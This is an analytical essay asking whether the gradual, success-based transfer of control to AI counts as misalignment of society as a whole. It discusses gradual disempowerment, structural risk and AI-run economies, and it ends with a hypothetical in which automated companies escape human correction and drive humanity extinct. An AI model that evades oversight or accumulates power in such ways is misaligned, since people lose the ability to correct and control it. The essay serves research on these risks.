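# Whether Losing Control of AI Through Its Success Is a Misalignment of Society as a Whole

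## How control over AI could be lost while every system works

Loss of control over AI usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off an AI system. Some researchers describe another way people could lose control of their future. Firms, governments and households hand decisions to AI systems one after another, every system works properly, and people end up with little power over the result. A *success-based account* is one in which people lose control although the AI systems do what their operators intend. *Control transfer* is the shift of effective power over outcomes from people to AI systems and AI-run institutions, through many separate decisions to delegate and without a seizure of power.

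AI researchers call a system misaligned when it does not do what people want. A natural reply to the success-based account is that control transfer is another case of misalignment, in which the misaligned system is a market or a whole civilization rather than a machine. Whether this is right depends on what "misalignment" means here and how much the reply is meant to settle.

### A country hands over its food supply

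In an invented case, a supermarket chain in a mid-sized country puts an AI system in charge of wholesale buying. The chain instructs it to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost that the law and the chain's contracts allow, and it does this well enough for the chain to cut its prices. Rival chains lose customers and install similar systems within two years. Farms and dairies cannot keep up with buyers that settle contracts in seconds at any hour, so they install AI systems to handle their sales. The human buyers retire, and nobody trains new ones because there are no jobs for them.

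The agriculture ministry first uses AI to decide subsidy claims, which cuts farmers' wait for a decision from seven months to a day. Later it lets AI set import quotas each week, and then draft regulations, partly because the neighbouring country does so and its exporters are gaining market share. Officials still sign everything, but one of them signs four hundred decisions a day.

A family asks an AI system to do the weekly shop and keep the bill low. The bill falls by a fifth, so the family also lets the system manage its budget, then its insurance, and eventually read the party programmes for it before an election.

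Fifteen years later, the small farms around the towns have gone and most people dislike what has replaced them. In a referendum, seventy percent vote to bring local farming back. The ministry's system drafts the rule that the minister asks for. The chains' buying systems comply with it and, since their owners still want the lowest lawful cost, move orders to plants across the border. One chain keeps buying from local farms out of conviction and has to raise its prices, so families' shopping systems, still instructed to keep the bill low, buy elsewhere. The chain gives up after two quarters. The minister could order every system switched off, but hardly anyone in the country has placed a wholesale order by hand in ten years, and the ministry estimates that food would run short in nine days. A slower plan, to retrain buyers over a decade and accept higher food prices in the meantime, ends as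 soon as a government loses an election over prices, and parliament repeals the rule.

No AI system in the food story disobeys, deceives anyone or takes a power that nobody gave it. Each owner can still give their system new instructions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and the country has lost that ability.

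*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the pressures in the food story and argues that replacing people with AI step by step could end human influence over society's main systems. A firm that keeps strict human oversight falls behind one that doesn't. Human expertise takes years to build, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Once a job looks likely to go to machines, employers and workers stop investing in the skill, which makes the machines more necessary. States face rivals abroad, and AI also gives them an administration that doesn't take bribes or build power bases of its own. The paper quotes an earlier version of the idea from Critch and Russell, who in 2023 described automated companies that come to deal mainly with one another because it is quicker, and end up with no commercial reason to protect human well-being. These arguments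 rest on incentives and historical comparison. Nobody has observed a handover on the scale of the food story, and the paper lists ways of measuring such a loss of influence as future work.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on handing tasks to AI agents, warns of a person who, like the official with four hundred signatures, keeps nominal authority over a decision but has lost any moral connection to its result. This happens partly because people who are asked to check things too often start to approve them by habit.

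The food story differs from two more familiar dangers, misuse and AI that pursues its own goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally having an AI system cause harm against its developer's intent, but nobody in the food story means any harm. An AI that pursues its own goals falls under what *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists as active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and the systems in the food story do neither.

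### Components, principals and two uses of "alignment"

The country's food supply is a *sociotechnical system*, made up of people, institutions and machines that interact as a whole. A *component* is one part of that system, whether an AI system, a firm, a public body or a person. A component's *principal* is the person or body it acts for. The buying system acts for the chain, the chain for its shareholders, and the ministry for the public.

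One person can therefore be a principal of more than one system. A mother in the food story is the principal of her family's shopping system and, as a voter, one of several million principals of the ministry. She told the shopping system to keep the bill low and voted for local farms, and she sincerely wanted both.

Safety engineers have analysed systems like this for decades. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply one of their methods to AI. Engineers using the method model an organisation and its machines as a structure of controllers, each of which has to keep some process within safe limits. They then look for accidents that could arise from interactions between parts as well as from broken parts. Barrett and colleagues write that control systems containing AI can lead to risk "even when every component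 is behaving exactly as intended". This gives the food story limited support, because they work out their framework for a simple arrangement and leave cases with several AI agents or no single controller for later. A national food supply has both features.

The word "alignment" has two current uses, which lead to opposite verdicts on the food story. The narrow use concerns an AI system and its operator. In the standard statement, from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers the AI's motives, but not what it knows or how well things turn out. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. An aligned AI would also try to find out what its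 operator wants, weighing the importance of the decision against the nuisance of asking, but it might misjudge that too. Christiano called alignment in this sense "intent alignment" in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research.

A success-based account requires *component alignment*, in which an AI system does what its own principal intends. Trying to do this is not quite enough, because if the buying system had tried but ordered the wrong grain, the trouble would have an ordinary cause. As the story describes them, the shopping system, the buying systems and the ministry's drafting system all meet this condition.

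In the broad sense, alignment depends on a system's results. Kulveit and colleagues use the word to mean "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want", individually or collectively, and they apply it to economies and states as readily as to AI systems. Alignment in this sense doesn't require motives, so the term can apply to a market, which has none. The term also doesn't imply that a system is just or unjust. The corresponding failure is *system-level misalignment*, in which the system as a whole produces outcomes that the people affected by it do not want. The food supply after fifteen years is a clear case, because seventy percent voted for something else and did not get it.

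Every AI system in the country can have component alignment while the food supply as a whole is misaligned. Using one definition of misalignment for both cases causes confusion. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by an international group of experts, calls AI systems misaligned if their goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The chain's buying system has a goal that fits the intentions of its developers and users but may well conflict with those of society, since that goal is the lowest lawful cost and society has just voted for something more expensive.

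### Three readings of "reduces to misalignment"

The *reduction claim* is that control transfer under success is system-level misalignment and nothing more. The claim can be read in at least three ways, and showing that it is true in one sense does not show that it is true in the others. It could mean that control transfer can be redescribed in terms of misalignment, that it belongs to the same class of risk as misaligned AI, or that misalignment explains why it happens.

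The food story counts as misalignment under the broad definition, because the food supply yields something that most people do not want. The same definition also fits traffic jams, high rents and any other social outcome that most people dislike, and it did so long before AI. Because it applies so widely, the description can be true of the food story and still add little to our understanding of it.

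People sort risks for a purpose. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind group them by the kind of remedy they need. They define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They treat it as a property of the AI system itself, so examining the model is enough to assess it, at least for given inputs. Structural risks are harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. The food story fits that description. An engineer could examine the buying system thoroughly and find nothing to repair, and if one chain switched to a gentler system, it would lose its customers. Shah and colleagues say that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment", meaning alignment between many AI systems and many people, would count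 as structural. They exclude structural risks from their technical programme because these often require new norms or institutions.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It lists loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability and bias, and puts matters such as the labour market and market concentration under a separate heading of systemic risks. The two schemes show that someone can accept the redescription in full and still have good practical reasons to classify the food story as something other than misalignment. They don't prove that it is a different sort of thing from misaligned AI. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and leave gaps, and sorting risks by final outcome might well put the food story with a machine takeover, since people end up powerless in both.

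The claim that society as a whole is misaligned is most demanding when read as an explanation. Misalignment inside the AI systems cannot explain what goes wrong in the food story, because the systems in it are aligned by assumption. That leaves misalignment of the whole. But if this means only that the food supply produces what people do not want, it restates the outcome without explaining it.

Suppose that the same country loses its small farms in the 1980s, with human buyers in every chain and human clerks in the ministry. People dislike the result just as much, and what they get is just as far from what they want. Parliament passes a law, the buyers reluctantly change their orders, and within a few years there are farms around the towns again. System-level misalignment was equally present in both versions, but only the 1980s country could correct it, so something other than the misalignment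 must explain the difference. Possible explanations from the original story include the vanished skills, the speed of the contracts, the nine days of food, and the fact that any party that acted alone would lose business to the others.

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that the misalignment goes deeper in the later case because it has reached the means by which people used to correct the economy. That may be right, but the explanation then lies in how those means stopped working, which the defender has to supply. The food story as told already fits the redescription, while the other two readings could be false given the same facts.

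### Three positions

Writers who accept that something like the food story could happen, or who at least take it seriously, divide over where the failure lies.

Some people argue that losing control of AI while every system works is the alignment problem at a larger scale and needs no separate category. In their view, the failure belongs to the market, the state or the civilization as a whole, which has stopped giving people what they want.

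On the *no-failure view*, people can lose control to AI systems even when every component meets the standard that applies to it. People lost control even though the chains, the ministry, the families and their AI systems each did what that standard required.

On the *hidden-failure view*, any believable story of losing control over AI includes an AI system or institution that failed its principal, even if every system seemed to work. For example, a drafting system may never have warned the minister what the country was giving up, or a ministry may have given away powers it held on the public's behalf.

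## The view that the whole system is misaligned

The reduction claim needs an explanation of why people can no longer correct a system they dislike. In the food story, the 1980s country brought its farms back by passing a law, but a similar law had no effect in the later country. Kulveit and colleagues offer an explanation for whole societies, arguing that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because these systems could not run without people. AI may remove that need, and they call the loss of human influence that could follow *gradual disempowerment*.

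Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Large systems such as governments and economies broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, the deliberate steering weakens along with the reliance, and the results may drift away from what people want.
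4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen misalignment in the others.
6. If they drift far enough, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Explicit alignment is deliberate steering, while *implicit alignment* is the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they depend on human work and participation. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

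In the 1980s version of the food story, the chains needed buyers to fill their shelves, and the ministry needed clerks. Parliament's law worked because those people were there to carry it out. In the later version, the referendum still takes place, so the explicit part survives on paper, but the chains and the ministry no longer need the voters' help to do their work. A defender of the reduction claim can now say that the later misalignment is worse because the dependence that used to limit it has gone.

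### Why the economy, culture and the state have needed people

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. These figures overlap because one measures income and the other measures spending. Kulveit and colleagues use them to describe a loop. People earn most of their money by working, they spend it on what they want, and firms produce what sells. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas all want to earn a living, and because the customer has earned the money for it at another job.

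Earlier machines left this loop in place because they took over narrow tasks and people moved on to more complicated ones. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to decide which sum to do. AI systems may eventually do both, which would leave people with fewer and fewer jobs to move into. Wages would then make up a shrinking share of income, and household spending would shrink too unless governments redistributed money on an unprecedented scale. Firms would produce more for other buyers, including businesses run by AI.

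People would also lose their deliberate means of influence. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers overnight, and companies could use AI for work that people refuse to do on principle. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people would be unable to afford necessities even as the economy grew fast. Alternatively, people might stay rich and lose only their say over what the economy produces.

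An obvious objection is that the profits have to go to somebody, and if people own the AI systems, they can spend the money as they like. Rob Wiblin raised this in an interview recorded in August 2025 with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see the new industries growing, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He fears something similar for a small group of people with legal title to a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's economy. These owners would produce nothing and understand little of what went on, and their title might be hard to enforce.

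Duvenaud called this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and accepted that people might go on collecting a small rent forever. So the argument better supports the claim that people would lose their bargaining power as workers than the claim that they would lose their income as owners, though people who own nothing would not have that income to protect them.

Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They treat it as a population of ideas that compete to spread. Recipes, crafts and money spread partly because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ideas spread too, but less far, because the communities they ruined tended to lose out to rivals, taking the ideas with them. If AI systems can write, choose and pass on ideas among themselves, a harmful idea may no longer need a healthy human community to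 survive. It could also spread faster than people learn to resist it.

Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and both became part of the training data of later models. Models from other companies then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues note that the harm was small. People also did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney funny or alarming, so the case shows that a machine-made pattern can spread through human culture, but not yet that culture can do without people.

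Culture also complicates the definition of alignment. Because culture shapes what people want, it could drift a long way while its members remained content with it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that one can still ask how different cultures affect people's welfare. But their definition refers to what people want, so this reply departs from it.

States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police, officials and judges. Kulveit and colleagues follow Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist who argued in 1990 that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. A government that wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictatorships depend on people too, because somebody has to staff the security services, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

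AI could take over each of these functions. A government could live on taxes from AI companies, watch its citizens with automated surveillance, and use AI systems to draft and interpret its laws. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He also expects that people without jobs would have more time to protest, and that a government that no longer needed their labor would have less reason to let them move freely.

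### What oil states show

A *rentier state* lives mainly on income that does not come from its people's work, such as oil revenue, so it needs its citizens' money less than other governments do. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to illustrate what happens when a government can manage without taxing its people. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, likewise remark that such governments have often neglected their citizens despite vast wealth. Neither group tests the claim, which political scientists have debated for decades.

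In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with larger oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. The pattern held outside the Middle East as well. Exports of other minerals were also associated with authoritarian rule, but exports of other commodities were not.

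Ross then tested three possible reasons. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, or it can spend the money on internal security. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social changes, such as better education and more specialised jobs, that tend to lead to democracy. He found at least limited support for all three. Low taxation is the closest match to implicit alignment, since a government that taxes its citizens little needs their consent less. The security explanation is also relevant, because automated policing would give a government a similar advantage.

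Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). When researchers compare countries, it is hard to separate the effect of oil from the countries' other differences. Weak institutions, for instance, may keep a country a dictatorship and also leave it reliant on oil because it fails to build other industries. Haber and Menaldo assembled much longer historical records and followed each country over time to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on its resources. They also compared its path with an estimate of how it would have developed without those resources. They found no link between growing reliance and authoritarian rule, and many of their results pointed towards more democracy.

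Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took far more of it, and Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy afterward. This timing fits the theory of implicit alignment, which predicts an effect only once the money reaches the government.

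The dispute leaves the mechanism plausible but unproven. It is also about how democratic governments are, which is only a rough guide to whether people get what they want. Oil revenue replaces taxes and little else. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and staff its army, so in this respect the evidence from oil states may understate what would happen if machines did that work as well.

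Norway, however, was an established democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a government's new source of income, although Norway also kept taxing its citizens heavily and so never stopped needing them. The country in the food story also starts out as a democracy, so Norway may matter more for its prospects than the average of a hundred other countries.

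### How misalignment spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the large systems of a society influence one another whether or not the influence benefits people. This challenges the usual expectation that these systems will correct one another, with governments regulating markets and public opinion restraining governments. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Companies that build AI now have commercial reasons to resist some regulation of it, and most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

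Using one system to repair another can also damage the first. Suppose that AI takes over most jobs, and the government taxes the profits and pays everyone an income. Households can pay their bills again, but the government no longer needs their taxes, and they now need its payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a shifted burden, because the economy now serves people only as long as the state chooses to make it, and the state has less reason to listen to them than before.

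The same thing can happen with culture. If the state regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what voters read and hear. If reformers instead give voters more direct power over the state, government becomes more exposed to any effect those media have had on public opinion.

This argument shows only that correction can fail. Helpful influence travels along the same routes, and many governments did eventually restrict tobacco advertising. But there were doctors, officials and voters who had no reason to depend on the tobacco industry. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because firms, governments and households would all have reasons to rely on it at the same time. In the food story, the ministry, the chains and the families all rely on AI by the time of the referendum, so nobody independent of it is left to enforce a change.

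### Corporations as slow AI

The idea that a society's institutions can be misaligned is older than the current worry about AI. In December 2017 the science fiction writer Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that artificial intelligence had existed for centuries as corporations, which he called "very old, very slow AIs". Boing Boing (2017) reported on the talk and counted the writer Ted Chiang among those who share this view.

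Stross started from the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that AI researchers use. It imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which therefore turns everything it can reach into paperclips, whatever happens to people. He argued that corporations behave similarly. They make different things and have different official purposes, but they all seek revenue, because a company that doesn't make money goes bust or gets bought. Sometimes a company finds it easier to do this by changing the law than by improving its product.

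Stross's main example was the car. Manufacturers, oil companies, road builders and insurers formed a system that reshaped cities around driving and, by the figures he cited, killed about 1.25 million people a year in accidents. Nobody in that system wanted the deaths. He credited regulation with making cars much safer since the 1950s, when seat belts were not standard. But regulators often come from the industry they supervise, and they can be slow. The European rule on website cookies arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track visitors.

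Legal scholars and economists have made related points. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Leggett, who observed that where regulation is weak, a corporation can be legally obliged to harm people if its shareholders would gain. They also cite MacInnes and co-authors, who argue that when states compete, effective practices become compulsory even if they are bad for the population.

This history helps the reduction claim by making the transfer of control look familiar. On Stross's account, a market full of companies that pursue revenue was already misaligned in the 1950s, and AI only makes the companies faster. However, he chose examples that fit the comparison, and it doesn't explain why cars have seat belts if corporations have been indifferent optimizers for centuries. Implicit alignment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, offers an explanation of what limited this misalignment.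 As Stross himself noted, corporations relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half, and those employees were also drivers, voters and parents. A carmaker needed people to build its cars and to buy them, and the governments that regulated it needed those same people's votes and taxes. A carmaker run by AI systems and selling to other AI-run companies would be free of most of these limits.

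### Whose goals an AI system serves

A distinction from economics makes the reduction claim more exact. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) separates direct alignment from social alignment. *Direct alignment* means that an AI system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to anyone else. *Social alignment* means that it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects. Direct alignment is close to component alignment, which all the AI systems in the food story have.

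One example shows how much direct alignment depends on the operator. A man named Mark builds a recommendation system that keeps people on his social network for as long as possible, and it turns out to increase political polarization. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and it damaged something else he cared about. If he doesn't mind and carries on, the same software with the same effects on the public is directly aligned, and the failure is social.

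The two kinds of alignment differ because of what economists call externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. An AI system has externalities if it intrudes on people's privacy or lowers wages by displacing workers. Social alignment allows an operator to cause some harm to others for the sake of the benefits, as long as the balance is the one society would choose.

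Finding out what society would choose is hard. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no general method can combine everybody's preferences into a complete and consistent ranking for society, apart from letting one person decide. They therefore settle for a partial ranking based on what people widely agree on, such as that saving lives is good. They count an AI system as socially aligned if it does not go against these points of agreement. Where people disagree, their standard doesn't apply until the matter is resolved through politics.

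Whether an AI system counts as aligned also depends on which group is considered. A system that wins customers for a company may suit everyone with a stake in the company but hurt its rivals. Korinek and Balwit still count it as aligned with society, since most societies accept that companies compete.

By this standard, the food story is a less clear case than it first appears. Seventy percent of voters wanted local farms back, a large majority but well short of the near-universal agreement that Korinek and Balwit have in mind. Someone could say that the country simply disagreed about food. A defender of the reduction claim can fairly answer that almost everyone in a democracy, including many who voted the other way, agrees that a referendum's result should take effect. The chains' buying systems broke no law, but they went against that agreement when they complied with the new rule and moved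 their orders abroad.

Korinek and Balwit apply their test to one AI system at a time. Edelman and colleagues extend it to the surrounding institutions, whose goals may conflict with everyone else's. They propose *full-stack alignment*, which means aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time with what people value. The layers of the "stack" run from individual users through AI systems and companies to markets and governments.

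Edelman and colleagues attribute much of the problem to people's wishes getting lost as they pass between the layers of the system. A person joins a social network hoping for meaningful connection. The recommendation system records how long the person stays, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each layer responds accurately to the signal it receives, but nothing of the original wish reaches the top. Some shared aims never become a signal. Parents and voters may want schools to produce creative, well-rounded citizens, but political debate centres on test scores because those are available. Institutions also take years or decades to revise their goals, which is too slow to keep up with the technology.

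Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to use what they call thick models of value, so that people's wishes stay intact. A shopping website records that a customer chose one product over another. A thick model would also record what the customer cares about and why, so that it could tell a lasting value from a habit or an addiction. They report one such experiment, by Klingefjord and co-authors, in which participants discussed with a chatbot how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what they thought mattered in such a decision, and participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

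This is encouraging evidence that people who disagree can accept a common procedure, but we can learn little from it about whether a company would act on the result when doing so costs money. Edelman and colleagues also describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

Lost information explains part of the food story. The families' shopping systems had no information about how the families felt about farms. If the systems had accounted for what the families cared about, they might have paid a little more to stay with the one chain that kept buying locally.

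By the time of the referendum, though, everybody knew what the voters wanted. The country could not act on the vote because it had lost the people and skills it needed, and a better record of its citizens' values would not have brought them back. Loss of dependence, the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, fits this later stage better. The two accounts are complementary, since distorted signals can lead a society to give up its means of correction before anyone has asked whether it wants to.

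### The same questions at every level

Treating the whole system as misaligned is attractive mainly because the same questions then apply to an AI system, a company and a country. Korinek and Balwit count all of these as agents, meaning anything that can usefully be described as pursuing goals. When one agent, the principal, delegates a task to another, something can go wrong when the principal works out what it wants, when it conveys this to the other agent, and when that agent turns it into action.

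In the food story, the chain's owners knew they wanted low costs, told the buying system so, and got them. The voters also knew what they wanted and told the government, but the government could not deliver the farms. The case of the mother and her shopping system is less clear. She asked for a low bill and got one, but she may never have worked out how much she valued a low bill if it meant losing the farms.

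Implicit alignment also raises the question of what happens to an agent that ignores its principal. The chain would replace a buying system that overspent, and shareholders would dismiss managers who let costs rise. Voters can remove a government, but the next one inherits the same buying systems and the same nine days of food. A chain lost nothing by disregarding the voters, and the one that listened to them lost its customers. Asking this question at each level shows where people's wishes stop having any force, which a report on the buying system alone would not show.

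Using one concept also lets researchers borrow methods from one another. Korinek and Balwit argue that an economist who designs a pay scheme and an engineer who gives an AI system its goals face versions of the same problem. Neither can fully determine what the agent will do, so both look for indirect ways to align its behaviour with their aims. Kulveit and colleagues hope for a field of "ecosystem alignment" that would study whole societies of people and machines, drawing on ecology and institutional economics. They consider it an open question what it would mean for a system that large to serve the interests of the individuals in it.

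## The view that nothing in the system fails

Calling the food supply misaligned suggests that something in it went wrong. People who think nothing failed agree that the country got a result most of its people dislike and cannot undo, but they deny that any part of the system did worse than it should have.

Each kind of component in the system has its own standard. An AI system should do what its principal intends. A firm should serve its owners within the law, a public body should carry out its legal duties, and a person should choose sensibly among the options they have. None of these standards requires a component to keep the whole country in control of its future, so people could lose that control even if every component met its own standard.

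### Structural risk

In the late 2010s, writers usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way that nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, such as a criminal's act or a machine's malfunction. A technology can also cause harm from much earlier in the chain of events, by changing which actions make sense for people.

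Proponents of this view cite the European railway network in 1914. Its timetables interlocked, so a country that wanted to mobilise its army had to decide quickly and mobilise completely. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, this helped turn a crisis among governments that were mostly defending themselves into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways made war more likely even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them.

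AI could affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. A nuclear state feels fairly safe as long as it can strike back after an attack. If AI helped rivals track its submarines and missiles, the state would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish these cases by asking what would happen if one person or organisation behaved differently. A hacker who decided not to attack would prevent a misuse, and a more careful engineer would prevent an accident. In a structural case, the risk would stay about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

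Structural causes can also lie behind an ordinary accident. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. This pressure explains the engineers' decision but doesn't clear them of blame, so showing that a harm had structural causes doesn't show that nobody failed.

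Dafoe later co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, whose definition of structural risk depends on the same question about changing one agent. Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues summarise structural risks as harms from interaction in which "no single agent is at fault".

The definition and the summary don't always match. Suppose ten people each put a lethal dose of poison in the same well. Stopping any one of them would save nobody, so the harm fits the definition, yet all ten are guilty. The no-failure view depends on the claim about fault, so its supporters have to establish that claim separately by looking at what each component did and what it owed to others.

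Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, discussed this sense of the word in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post about how to classify AI risks. He wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Another commenter placed negligence between accident and misuse. The food story could naturally be described as negligence instead, since someone might say that the ministry handed over its work without enough care.

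### Accidents in which every part works

Engineers and sociologists studied accidents without a culprit long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will occasionally have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily observe. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have hardly any chance to intervene.

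One of his main cases was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979 a relief valve there stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

Perrow called such accidents normal because the design of the system makes them likely sooner or later. But his accidents begin with small faults, like the stuck valve, that combine in unexpected ways. So although they show that blaming one part for a disaster can be misleading, they do not show that a disaster can happen when no part is faulty.

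Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that safety is a property of a whole system and reliability a property of its parts, and that a system can have one without the other. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators never recovered the craft, but they concluded that its legs had probably produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and that the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. Engineers knew that the legs produced such signals, and both the legs and the software met their specifications.

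Somebody had still made a mistake, because the people responsible for the whole craft had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact. But nobody designed a country's food supply, and nobody in the food story had the job of checking how the chains' buying systems, the ministry's drafting system and the families' shopping systems would work together. A supporter of the no-failure view can therefore argue that nobody did this job badly.

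Barrett and colleagues apply Leveson's method to AI. After mapping who controls what, the analyst considers four ways each controller's actions could become unsafe. The controller might not act when action is necessary, or it might act unnecessarily, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each of these might happen.

Several of the reasons Barrett and colleagues identify fit the food story, and none of them requires a malfunction. Controllers may know they should take a system offline but refuse because an essential service depends on it, like the minister with nine days of food. They may be too slow for the system they supervise, like the official with four hundred decisions a day. Governments may relax a safeguard because they want an advantage over stricter countries, or because no accident has happened yet, though that could be luck.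 Citing Leveson, Barrett and colleagues add that controls often weaken over the years as organisations become complacent and controllers' understanding of the system goes out of date.

Barrett and colleagues drew up this list of possibilities to check. They reasoned about a human controlling a system that contains AI, and tried the list out on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They have no data on how often any of the possibilities occurs.

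The engineering tradition also gives the no-failure view less support than the view may seem to need. On Leveson's account, an accident always means that the controls on the system were inadequate. She would agree that the legs and the software had not failed, but she would still say that something had gone wrong.

### The production web

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch extended this kind of thinking from machines to whole economies. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes *robust agent-agnostic processes*, which tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps.

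His simplest example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone.

His main example is a story about companies that he calls the production web. In it, software firms start selling AI "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff and even settle disputes without them. Companies use it to replace managers at various levels, including some chief executives, and companies that hold back lose ground.

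The most automated companies can negotiate fastest, so they do more and more business with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join with robotic factories that can build almost anything, and together they can operate without outside help. One of them develops an AI engineer that improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous payments.

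People enjoy plentiful goods at very low prices. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a useful record of the companies' dealings. Legal cases against the companies are hard to bring because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content.

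By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies no longer need to please people. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

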